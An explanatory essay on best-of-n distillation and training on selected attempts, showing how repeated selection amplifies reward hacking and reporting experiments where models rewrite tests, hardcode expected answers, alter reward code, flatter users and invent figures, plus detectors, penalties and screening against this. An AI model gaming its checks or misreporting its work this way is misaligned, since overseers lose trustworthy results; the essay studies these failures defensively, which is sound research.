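
Under ideal conditions, a second round of training with the same pass/fail grader changes nothing, because every attempt already passes. The share of gamed attempts on the easy task stays at 2 percent. A grader that ranks attempts can still select among the passing ones.

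### Best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy so that a single draw is distributed like the winner of n draws, so the user needs one run instead of n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a version of it in *BOND* (2024).

The training target is the winner distribution described earlier, which multiplies each attempt's original probability by a weight based on its rank. A trained network rarely matches this target exactly, so the developer has to decide which mismatches to penalise most. Two standard measures of mismatch are the forward and backward Kullback–Leibler divergences. The forward divergence averages over the target's winners, so it is large when the policy rarely produces something that often wins. If the policy often produces something that rarely wins, the backward divergence is large, because it averages over the policy's own attempts.

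Suppose the winning attempts at the shipping task split almost evenly between two sound repairs, A and B, and training could produce either of two imperfect policies.

| | Repair A | Repair B | Faulty repair | Forward divergence | Backward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

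The forward divergence is lower for the spread-out policy, which makes both sound repairs but also many faulty ones. The backward divergence is lower for the narrow policy, which makes few faulty repairs but almost never makes repair B.

To reduce the forward divergence, the developer samples n attempts from the original policy and trains the model to imitate the winner. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with one winner per task. Reducing the backward divergence requires reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes them more or less likely according to a reward. In BOND, the reward is the logarithm of the share of the original policy's attempts that score no higher. It is −4.6 for an attempt at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and −0.1 at the 90th percentile.

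This reward punishes poor attempts far more than it distinguishes between good ones. It also depends only on an attempt's rank, not the size of its score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make it more robust to reward hacking. They would help if the grader gave gamed work an absurdly high score, but a gamed attempt that ranks first still earns the maximum reward of zero.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues compared an equal weighting with each divergence alone on summarising news articles, with n = 8. The equal weighting reduced both divergences. Training on the forward divergence alone produced summaries that the grader ranked lower.

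With a large n, finding each winner takes more computation, and any error in estimating an attempt's rank is magnified. Sessa and colleagues also warn that if n is too large, the policy will eventually exploit the reward model's flaws. They keep n small and repeatedly update the policy that supplies the comparison attempts, which they call the anchor. The model learns to match the best of two draws from the anchor, the improved model becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats.

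The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three attempts per task at each step, two from the anchor and one from the model in training. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two attempts. It also receives a penalty of log 16 if its own attempt scores below both of them, and no penalty otherwise. An attempt of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the ideal reward. After every step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the model's (2 percent in the main experiments). Google DeepMind trained several of its open Gemma models with this method.

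### Four rounds with four attempts

Gains compound quickly over rounds of training, even when each round samples few attempts. Suppose n = 4 and each round trains the policy to match the distribution of winners exactly. After one round, a single draw is as good as the best of four original attempts. The second round selects the best of four such draws, which is as good as the best of 16 original attempts.

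If F(y) is the probability that an attempt from the original policy scores y or less, one ideal round of training on the best of n attempts changes that probability to F(y)ⁿ. The second round raises the result to the power n again. After M rounds, the probability is F(y) raised to the power n^M, so M ideal rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^M sampling from the original policy. Sessa and colleagues base their moving anchor on this identity.

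The table applies it to the earlier example, in which 1 percent of attempts are gamed, gamed attempts always rank first, and a gamed repair is worth nothing.

| Rounds | Attempts drawn per task so far | Equivalent n | Gamed share of the policy | Expected true quality of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.9% | 57.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 14.9% | 57.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 47.4% | 38.6 |
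| 4 | 16 | 256 | 92.4% | 6.0 |

When the company only selected among attempts, 1 percent of all attempts were gamed, however many it drew. Training on the winning attempts changes the policy itself. The grader's scores rise in every round, but true quality is already slightly lower after the second round than after the first.

If the rounds continue indefinitely, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the process converges to an equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player picks a policy, and its payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its attempt scores at least as high as the other's. In the 1 percent example, both players would always game the task.

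The model doesn't choose a strategy in response to a rival, even though the process resembles a contest. The developer repeats a fixed procedure, and the game describes where that procedure ends. Yang and colleagues also analyse a variant that mixes some of the original policy back in after each round. This variant converges to the equilibrium of a game in which players lose points for moving away from the original policy, so a suitable mixture can stop the policy from going all the way to the highest score.

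### The same outputs without training

After four ideal rounds of training, one run of the trained model is gamed 92.4 percent of the time, the same rate as the winner of 256 runs of the untrained model. Any given repair is equally likely to be delivered under either procedure, so a customer who saw only the delivered repairs could not tell which procedure the company had used.

The argument also applies to some reinforcement learning. Sessa and colleagues show that the winner distribution is the exact solution to a standard reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is the logarithm of an attempt's rank and there is a penalty for diverging from the original policy. The penalty has strength 1/(n − 1), so it weakens as n grows. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) likewise find that best-of-n sampling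 and this kind of reinforcement learning are essentially equivalent after a change of reward that keeps the attempts in the same order.

With a pass/fail grader, a model trained by ideal rejection-sampling fine-tuning produces what the user would get by running the original model until an attempt passes.

Training on winning attempts is equivalent to selecting them only for a particular task and grader, and only if training is perfect. In practice, training may be more worrying than selection because the two differ in where their effects appear, how long they last and how strong they can become.

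### New tasks and missing graders

Suppose the company trains the model on the shipping repairs and then asks it to fix a sales-tax calculation. Best-of-n sampling on the shipping task would have had no effect on the tax repair. Training may affect it, because training changes weights that the model uses for both tasks. The model may have learned to trace an order through the program, which would help, or to look for the test file and store the answers it finds there.

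Nobody can predict from the equivalence which of these will happen, because no one has sampled or graded any attempts at the tax task. Useful skills do carry over. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on one set of mathematics problems and found improvements on two others. Unwanted effects are less predictable. When a reward model chose the training examples in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), flattery of users increased, while reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could be chance.

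Training also makes the gaming on the original task persist after the company stops using best-of-256 sampling. The untrained model's chance of a gamed repair returns to 1 percent when it is run only once, but the trained model still games 92.4 percent of its runs, even if nobody grades them.

The difference matters when the company discovers the flaw in its grader. Suppose it adds secret tests that catch stored fees and draws ten new attempts. The untrained model will almost certainly produce at least one repair that isn't gamed, which the company can select using the new tests. With the trained model, there is a 45 percent chance that all ten are gamed. Dai and Du describe a general trade-off in which training lets later runs use less compute, but selection can adapt to a new grader without retraining the model.

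### Selection too strong to sample

Four rounds of four draws use 16 attempts per task but select as strongly as choosing the best of 256. Ten rounds use 40 attempts and are equivalent to choosing the best of about a million, which is more attempts than most users would run to fix a shipping fee. Training can therefore bring out behaviour so rare that best-of-n sampling would almost never produce it at any practical n.

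If one attempt in a million were gamed, best-of-100 sampling would return gamed work about once in 10,000 uses. Ten ideal rounds of training the policy on the best of four attempts would raise the gamed share of its attempts to 65 percent.

A real training run might never reach that figure, because the model needs examples to imitate. With 10,000 tasks and four draws at each, the first round has only a 4 percent chance of including a gamed attempt. If none appears, the grader has no gamed attempt to reward, and the behaviour may remain rare or disappear. If one appears and wins, the model may learn from it and produce more gamed attempts for the next round to select from. The ideal formula gives the average result with unlimited data, so it doesn't show how much a real run depends on chance.

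### Imperfect copies and the dispute over reinforcement learning

In the BOND experiments, the choice of which divergence to minimise made a difference, so the trained policies did not match the winner distribution exactly. If they had, both divergences would have been zero and the choice would not have mattered. A policy that doesn't match exactly might game a task more or less often than the winners do.

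Training sometimes departs from the ideal by making a model's answers less varied. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model with ordinary reinforcement learning. On held-out problems, the share it solved in one attempt rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1 to 51.6 percent. Ideal training with a penalty for diverging from the original policy would make every fully correct answer at least as likely as before on the tasks it covered. Because the model hadn't trained on these problems, the drop may mean that training fell short of the ideal on the tasks it covered, that what the model learned carried over poorly to new ones, or both.

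Alignment researchers have debated online whether such departures make reinforcement learning more dangerous than best-of-n sampling when both apply the same amount of optimisation. Those who think so argue that changing the weights can break the link between score and quality. A model may have partly separate mechanisms for being right and for earning high ratings, and training could strengthen the second without strengthening the first. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so it picks from attempts in which the original link is still present.

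Suppose score and true quality both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 1,000 attempts has an expected score of 82.4 and an expected quality of 66.2. Training could also raise the average score to 82.4 by changing only features that affect the grader's score but not quality, in which case expected quality would stay at 50.

Sceptics reply that training would probably strengthen both mechanisms and favour earning high ratings only slightly more, so the outcome might be much the same. They also doubt that best-of-n sampling would be safe if it optimised as strongly as training does. Reinforcement learning can move a model's output by 30 nats, and best-of-n sampling would need about 10 trillion draws to match that. In the 1 percent example, best-of-n sampling already delivers gamed work almost every time with a thousand draws.

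A penalty for diverging from the original policy makes training less likely to break the link between score and quality. If all the distributions in the example are normal, raising the average score to 82.4 while leaving quality at 50 requires 7.0 nats of divergence. Raising quality to 66.2 as well requires only 5.3, because that change is consistent with the original correlation. At the exact optimum, attempts with the same score keep their original proportions of good and gamed work, as they do under selection. The argument that reinforcement learning is worse therefore applies mainly when the penalty is weak or absent, or when training stops far from the optimum.

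### Training a policy for best-of-n use

A developer can also train a model assuming that users will still draw several attempts and keep the best. The goal is then to improve the best attempt instead of the typical one, and the resulting policy depends on n, the number of attempts.

Suppose the shipping error could be in either of two parts of the program, that the agent has time to investigate only one per run, and that it always finds the error when it looks in the right part. Part A is at fault in 60 percent of such cases and part B in the other 40 percent. The table shows how often the agent should look in part A.

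| Attempts the user will draw | Best share of runs that look in part A | Chance that at least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% |
| 10 | 51% | 99.9% |

With one attempt, it is best to bet on the likelier explanation every time. With ten, following a last-minute hunch about part B in one attempt does little harm, because other attempts will cover part A. The best policy therefore becomes more varied as the number of attempts increases.

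The number of attempts, n, shapes the policy during training, and the trained policy does not adjust if the user later changes n. Each later run is an independent draw. If the company trains the agent for ten attempts but draws only one, that attempt succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a policy trained for single use.

Chow and colleagues turned this idea into several training methods. The pass/fail version gives more weight to successes on tasks the model usually fails. With 32 attempts, raising the pass rate from 1 to 2 percent increases the chance of at least one success from 27.5 to 47.6 percent. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds almost nothing, since 32 attempts almost always include a success already.

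The tests used Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024. One method raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 60.0 to 67.0 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. On a coding benchmark, another method raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 61.6 to 67.1 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 percent.

More variety did not always make single attempts worse. One method, which trained the model to do well when a learned grader picks among its attempts, raised accuracy with 32 attempts from 26.8 to 30.8 percent and single-attempt accuracy from 22 to 26 percent. The untrained model was evidently far from the best policy for any n, so training could improve both. The two-part example assumes the agent has no such room for improvement.

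Bagirov and colleagues use a similar objective for graders that award partial credit. They call it max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. During training, they draw several attempts, consider every group of k, and credit each member of a group with the group's best score.

Suppose three attempts pass 20, 50 and 90 percent of the tests, and k is 2. The three pairs have best scores of 50, 90 and 90. The two weaker attempts get the same credit because each belongs to one pair with a best score of 50 and one with a best score of 90. The strongest gets more because both of its pairs have a best score of 90. Ordinary reinforcement learning would discourage the 20 percent attempt much more strongly than the 50 percent one. Under max@k, a risky attempt that fails badly is penalized no more than one that fails respectably, since neither is the best attempt.

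The table compares the methods after one pass through the training problems. Each cell gives the average percentage of tests passed, first by a single attempt and then by the best of 128.

| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Max@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 31.7%, then 71.0% | 39.7%, then 68.8% | 37.0%, then 71.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.6%, then 59.8% | 33.9%, then 58.6% | 33.8%, then 61.6% |

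Max@k training gave the best result with 128 attempts on both benchmarks and kept most of the improvement in single attempts, but its advantage was modest. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not always lower the score with 128 attempts. With four passes through the problems, it reached 60.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the original model, and 69.6 percent on CodeContests, still below the original.

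Giving extra weight to rare successes is risky when the grader is flawed. One of Chow and colleagues' pass/fail methods learns only from successes and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. With 32 attempts, a success on a task with a 1 percent pass rate gets a weight of 0.85, and a success on a task with a 51 percent pass rate gets almost none. In the earlier example, this method would learn almost entirely from gamed work, because every pass on the hardest task is gamed and nearly every pass on the easy task is honest.

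Another of their methods allows the grader that picks the winner to differ from the reward that trains the policy. The company could use the forty known tests to choose among the attempts, as it would in ordinary use, and reward the winner only if it also passes a set of secret tests. A program with forty stored fees might still be selected, but training would make such programs less likely.

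## What experiments on training with selected attempts found

In the ideal calculation, training on the best of four attempts raises the share of gamed attempts from 1 to 92 percent in four rounds. Real training differs from this ideal, so its effect has to be measured. Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, and an experiment that measures gaming only after both stages cannot show which one caused it.

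### Two messages and twenty simulated readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) has the design closest to a contest. A model wrote two versions of a message, twenty simulated readers chose between them, and the model then learned to imitate the version most readers preferred. The messages were sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told the model to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

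OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated the readers from short character sketches, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The readers judged only the messages, so an invented detail carried no penalty if it sounded plausible. Both messages came from the same model and the prompts did not mention a rival message, so the competition the study describes took place entirely in the selection.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand items per task and tested them on another thousand. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results of imitation alone. The win rates are against the untrained model, and the other cells give the share of messages with each kind of harm before and after training.

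| Task | Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Win rate | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.91%, then 1.43% | 2.28%, then 2.41% |
| Elections | Win rate | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Elections | Figures not in the source | 5.70%, then 6.97% | 5.08%, then 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.69%, then 30.01% | 23.02%, then 24.45% |
| Social media | Win rate | 55.4% | 52.8% |
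| Social media | Figures not in the source | 1.66%, then 3.97% | 7.78%, then 6.64% |
| Social media | Encourages unsafe acts | 1.60%, then 1.69% | 0.98%, then 1.24% |

Nine of the ten measures of harm rose. The exception was in Llama's social media posts, where invented figures, which El and Zou call disinformation, became about 15 percent less common.

Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The changes in Llama's misrepresentation and Qwen's encouragement of unsafe acts were smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the same kind. Only the checking was repeated, so the repeats do not show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again.

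The study's abstract gives a stronger impression than these figures do. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from imitation alone with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from a variant in which the model also learns to predict the readers' comments. With imitation alone, the same model's misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. The abstract's 188.6 percent rise in disinformation also comes from the variant.

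The win rates show that the models learned only part of what the readers preferred. If readers ranked messages consistently, a model that perfectly imitated the better of two messages would beat the untrained model two-thirds of the time, but the highest win rate in the table is 56.3 percent.

Selection may not explain all of the harm either. Choosing the better of two attempts can at most double how often any kind of attempt appears, and it comes close to that only if the kind is rare and nearly always wins. After training, Qwen's social media posts with invented figures became 2.4 times as common. The excess over two is small enough to be chance, but it seems unlikely that posts with invented figures won almost every comparison. Some of the increase may come from the training itself, regardless of which messages were used. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy of the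 model on a randomly chosen message from each pair, but they compared their trained models only with untrained ones.

A repeat of the experiment used a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. All six win rates rose again, but five of the ten measures of harm fell. Qwen's invented figures on social media, which had more than doubled with the first audience, became 12 percent less common. Misrepresentation and populist language rose for both models with both audiences. What the models learned therefore depended partly on details of the grader that a developer might consider unimportant.

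### Training on unselected answers

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* includes the kind of control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks. The researchers first trained open models to misbehave in a particular way, such as gaming tasks or agreeing with users' wrong answers. They then trained each model on its own outputs and measured how much the misbehaviour changed.

Selection by a reward model increased flattery, while gaming fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could be chance. In the control, the model wrote one answer to each prompt and trained on it without any selection. Gaming still fell in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, so selection by the reward model explains little of the decline in gaming.

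The results differed for flattery, which fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five methods that score, compare or revise answers. This suggests that selection contributed to flattery, although only one of the methods differed clearly from the control in a direct comparison.

The study's explanation is that flattering answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while gamed answers took many forms, so a model that trains on its own outputs may reinforce the flattery and lose some of the gaming. Earlier training also mattered. Flattery rose by 19.8 points in a Llama model without instruction training but hardly changed in the instruction-trained version.

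Drawing more candidates had no consistent effect on gaming. In one Llama model, selection by the model's own confidence lowered gaming by 17.1 points with one candidate per prompt and 9.8 points with sixteen. In most tests, the score was almost unrelated to misbehaviour, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate could make little difference. In the shipping example, by contrast, gamed attempts always rank first, so these experiments do not contradict it.

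The decline in gaming also did not extend to larger models. The results above come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, or weights. In models with 70 billion, gaming rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. There was one run for each combination of two models and five methods. The researchers suggest that larger models game tasks more consistently, which would make the behaviour easier to reinforce.

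### Too few winners to train on

Expert iteration can also stall because sampling finds too few winning attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues encountered this in 2024 when they trained gpt-4o-mini on a series of tasks that rewarded only gaming. They ran one round of sampling and training on each task and stopped if they had fewer than ten winning attempts.

The first task rewarded agreement with a user's philosophical views, and the second rewarded high ratings for bad poems. The third was the checklist task described earlier with an added note that the user would check, and the fourth was the same task without the note. The table shows the number of winning attempts available for training in each of three runs.

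| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's philosophy | 336 | 310 | 282 |
| Overrating poems | 20 | 10 | 59 |
| Checklist with a note | Too few | Too few | 19 |
| Checklist without a note | Not reached | Not reached | 342 |

Two of the three runs stalled at the third task. In the other run, training on related tasks led the model to game the fourth task 342 times within a budget of 100,000 output tokens. The original model had never done so in more than 10,000 draws.

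McKee-Reid and colleagues also let the model reflect and retry during training, as in their test without training, for up to five attempts. They trained only on the attempt that succeeded. Two of three runs then completed the series. On a final task used only for evaluation, models from two runs occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which never happened with standard sampling. The trained models did this without being prompted to reflect, because reflection was used only when collecting training examples.

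This shows how a better search for winners can supply gamed examples that ordinary sampling would miss. But the tasks rewarded only gaming, so every training example was gamed, and the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when most winning attempts are honest. It also used one small, now outdated model.

### From 1.2 percent of the examples to most of the attempts

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied training data with only a few gamed examples. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model receives one file with the numbers and a blank for the answer, and another with a test that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers check every answer against the original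 puzzle, so they know exactly which passes are gamed.

The training examples came from another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It wrote about 16,000 answers, and Khalifa and colleagues kept all 15,599 that passed, including nearly 190 (about 1.2 percent) that were gamed. The researchers had not asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution.

Smaller open models then learned to imitate the 15,599 answers. Because almost all of those answers were honest, the models gamed almost none of the puzzles, as one would expect. A developer who tested them at this stage would probably have seen no problem.

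The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that passed the test and had the right format. In two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, gaming rose to between 80 and 90 percent during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed 96.3 percent of the puzzles when it always produced the most likely next token. It gamed 85.0 percent with ordinary random sampling, which users rely on when they draw several attempts.

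Among the other models, Llama 3.1 8B hardly gamed the puzzles at all, and two smaller ones, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, gamed fewer than 20 percent of them. But in a separate test with 2,000 training examples, 5 percent of them gamed, Llama 3.2 3B eventually gamed about 80 percent of the puzzles. That set had only 100 gamed examples, fewer than the full training set, so the share of gamed examples appears to have mattered more than the number.

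Khalifa and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on eight models without imitation first, and two of them still learned to game the puzzles. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached a gaming rate of about 60 percent, always by changing the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from o4-mini's answers, almost always rewrote the test instead. This suggests that imitation taught the method and reinforcement learning made it common, though the comparison is between two different models.

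### Why gaming displaced honest solutions

Under ideal conditions, training with a pass/fail grader would keep honest and gamed passes in their original proportions, but in *Countdown-Code* gamed passes displaced honest ones. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on honest examples later solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The copy that gamed 96.3 percent must therefore have gamed many puzzles that it could have learned to solve.

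A likely reason is that gaming passes more reliably than honest work. Suppose a model games 1 percent of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time and that rate never improves. If the developer keeps only the passes and trains on them, the odds of gaming grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, each round. After ten rounds, the model games 63 percent of its attempts, and after twenty, over 99 percent.

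The ideal result assumes that the model can learn to pass every time without cheating. In this example it cannot, so every round favours cheating, which never fails. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model differently from repeated imitation, but it also favours whichever method earns more reward on average.

The habit carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models ordinary coding problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some tests visible and others hidden. Of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, 38 percent were gamed after both stages of training, up from 3 percent in the original model. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 percent after imitation and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

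The method of gaming was also different. On HumanEval, the models wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs, as Carl did with the forty fees. A language model judged which solutions were gamed, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. On harder problems, a smaller share of solutions, between 10 and 14 percent, was gamed after both stages.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same starting point

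*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of training. The prompts in its mathematics and coding tasks contained a disguised hint that revealed the answer. The questions in its logic task were multiple-choice, so the model could guess. The researchers used reinforcement learning until gaming had appeared but was not yet dominant, then continued training from that point in different ways.

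The table gives true accuracy. For mathematics and code, an answer counted only if the model still got it right when the hint was wrong.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Imitating randomly chosen correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Imitating answers that appeared honest | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

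Unfiltered imitation lowered true accuracy on code, as mentioned earlier, but raised it slightly on the other two tasks. Continued reinforcement learning lowered true accuracy on all three and removed almost all real ability in mathematics. On code, the two kinds of training did about equally badly.

Reinforcement learning kept drawing new attempts from a model that was gaming more and more. Imitation used one set of attempts from the starting model, which still solved many problems properly. Because there was only one round of imitation, these results do not show what repeated imitation would have done.

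### Cleaning the training data

Khalifa and colleagues tested the simplest remedy: they removed every gamed example before imitation, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Gaming stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, the highest share of any condition. The examples need checking only once, before training begins, but the check must reliably tell honest passes from gamed ones. The web shop could run its winning repairs on secret tests before using them as training examples.

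Clean data worked here for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to game the puzzles from reinforcement learning alone. It might not work for the two models that had learned to do so, since they found a loophole without any examples to imitate.

For tasks without an exact check, *Gradient Fingerprints* estimates which answers are gamed. The method calculates how training on each answer would change the model's weights, then sorts the answers into two groups by the direction of that change. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects sixteen answers from each group to decide which group is gamed, and the developer trains on the other group.

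This approach gave the best true accuracy among the imitation methods on all three tasks (last row of the table). It still fell well short of models trained without the loophole, which reached 48.4 percent on mathematics and 36.5 percent on code. A competing detector did no better on code than choosing correct answers at random.

On mathematics, 88 percent of the answers that the method kept passed the test with a wrong hint. The remaining 12 percent is ten times the share of gamed examples that was enough for later reinforcement learning to amplify in *Countdown-Code*. A filter can therefore improve a model after imitation and still leave too many gamed examples for reinforcement learning to follow safely, though the researchers did not test reinforcement learning after filtering.

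### Penalties and prompts during reinforcement learning

A developer can also penalize gaming during reinforcement learning. When the model passed by gaming, Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from its reward of 1. All three penalties kept gaming below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model also kept getting better at solving the puzzles without gaming.

Even with the largest penalty, a gamed pass earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so the model could still gain by gaming a puzzle it could not solve. The penalty also required checking every attempt, though in this task the check only had to establish whether the model had altered the test or the original numbers.

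The benefit extended to new tasks. As the penalty increased, the gamed share of solutions that passed HumanEval's visible tests fell from 38 to 15 percent. On the harder problems, it fell from 14 to 3 percent.

Firmly warning the model not to change the test almost eliminated gaming, but it also reduced the share of puzzles solved honestly to zero. With a milder warning, that share settled at about 40 percent. A low rate of gaming can therefore mislead developers unless they also measure how much real work the model does.

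The opposite instruction worked better in one respect. In a method called inoculation prompting, the training prompt describes the loophole and how to use it, and the developer removes that text after training. The model gamed nearly every puzzle during training but almost none without that text, because it had learned to associate gaming with the instruction. Its honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

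### Screening out gamed attempts

Screening is closer to the filter used in rejection sampling. A detector examines each attempt during reinforcement learning, and the developer drops the ones it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda compared screening with penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using the model Qwen3-4B. In their coding task, the model could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without a detector, the model ended up gaming the task in all ten training runs.

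Dropping a gamed attempt withholds its reward but adds no penalty, so screening does nothing to discourage the gaming it catches. Any gamed attempt that the detector misses keeps its full reward and acts like the gamed examples that passed the filter in *Countdown-Code*.

For the detector, Wong and colleagues tried both a small classifier that read the model's internal activity and a larger language model that read its answers. Screening with the classifier still let through forms of gaming that it had failed to detect from the start. Screening with the language model worked no better than penalties.

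Results varied on two other tasks. In medical chats, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Combining screening by a more sensitive classifier with easier training questions reduced this agreement by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the partial credit. In a biography task that rewarded the number of facts, the same combination reduced gaming by only 9 points, and screening itself made the result slightly worse.

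Using easier problems reduced gaming even without a detector. On a set of coding problems where the model's initial success rate was 20 percent, all ten unmonitored runs ended in gaming. On an easier set, where the rate was 49 percent, six did. Across the experiments, gaming also began an average of 70 training steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of training on that set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some gaming rather than only delaying it.

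This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which gamed attempts made up a smaller share of the passes on easy tasks. The web shop could therefore start with simple fee calculations and add orders from several warehouses only once the agent can handle some of them honestly.

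## In what sense a trained policy responds to the incentive

After training, one of the models in *Countdown-Code* rewrote the test for nearly every puzzle, as a contestant who cared only about passing would. Carl stored forty fees because he expected them to win the shop's contest, but a trained agent may do the same without that expectation. It could be following a habit, reacting to a cue or trying to score well, and these lead to different behaviour when the shop changes its tests.

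An agent acting from habit repeats what won in the past. Suppose the company has trained its agent on winning repairs that stored the fees, and the agent now writes a table of stored answers for every calculation it repairs. If the folder has no tests to copy answers from, the agent copies them from the worked examples in the manual.

A cue-following agent adjusts to signs of the current grader. It stores answers when it finds a test file and writes a real calculation when it doesn't. It can do this without knowing what the tests are for.

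A score-seeking agent works out how the company will grade its attempt and does whatever it expects to score best. If a note in the folder says that short programs earn extra points, the agent writes a short program, even if training never rewarded short ones.

| Change, with no retraining | Habit | Cue-following | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes the test file | Still stores answers | Writes a calculation | Looks for other signs of how the grader works |
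| A note says that secret tests will decide | Still stores answers | Still stores answers if it sees a test file | Writes a calculation |
| A note offers points for short programs | No change | No change, unless training included such notes | Writes a shorter program |

Only the score-seeking agent resembles a contestant. A cue-following agent can also pass the earlier test for responding to an incentive, but only by responding to signs that training taught it to notice. A habit doesn't change until the company retrains the model. Real policies probably mix all three, and the mixture may differ between coding tasks and conversation.

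### Reward as selection

Ringer (2022) argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and dog training is misleading. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting on command sits more often because it likes biscuits. A model finishes its attempts before a separate program scores them, and the score goes to the training procedure, not to the model. Ringer suggests that a conscious model would wake with no memories, act, fall unconscious, and wake again with no memories and slightly different inclinations.

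In Ringer's alternative to the biscuit, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none of them ever got a biscuit. On this view, reward selects the model's parameters and is not an incentive for the model.

Some failures are easier to understand if reward only selects. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same scores in training, so selecting by score did not favor either one. If we think of reward as an incentive, we have to explain why an agent that wanted the coin stopped wanting it.

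The argument does not rule out score-seeking. Ringer describes two ways training can produce a model that deceives its human graders. The graders may reward deceptive answers by mistake, which makes them more common even if the model has no goal. Or training may favour a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the score, and deception may serve that goal.

Ringer adds that the goal would have to be something other than reward, since the model never sees the reward. This step is weaker, because a language model has read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning and can form an idea of what earns a high score without seeing its own score. A coding agent that runs the tests during its attempt even sees part of that score.

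Readers of the post also questioned the selection picture. Training moves in small steps from the current policy, so it may never reach a high-scoring policy if the policies along the way score badly. The selection picture can wrongly suggest a search through all possible policies for the one with the highest score.

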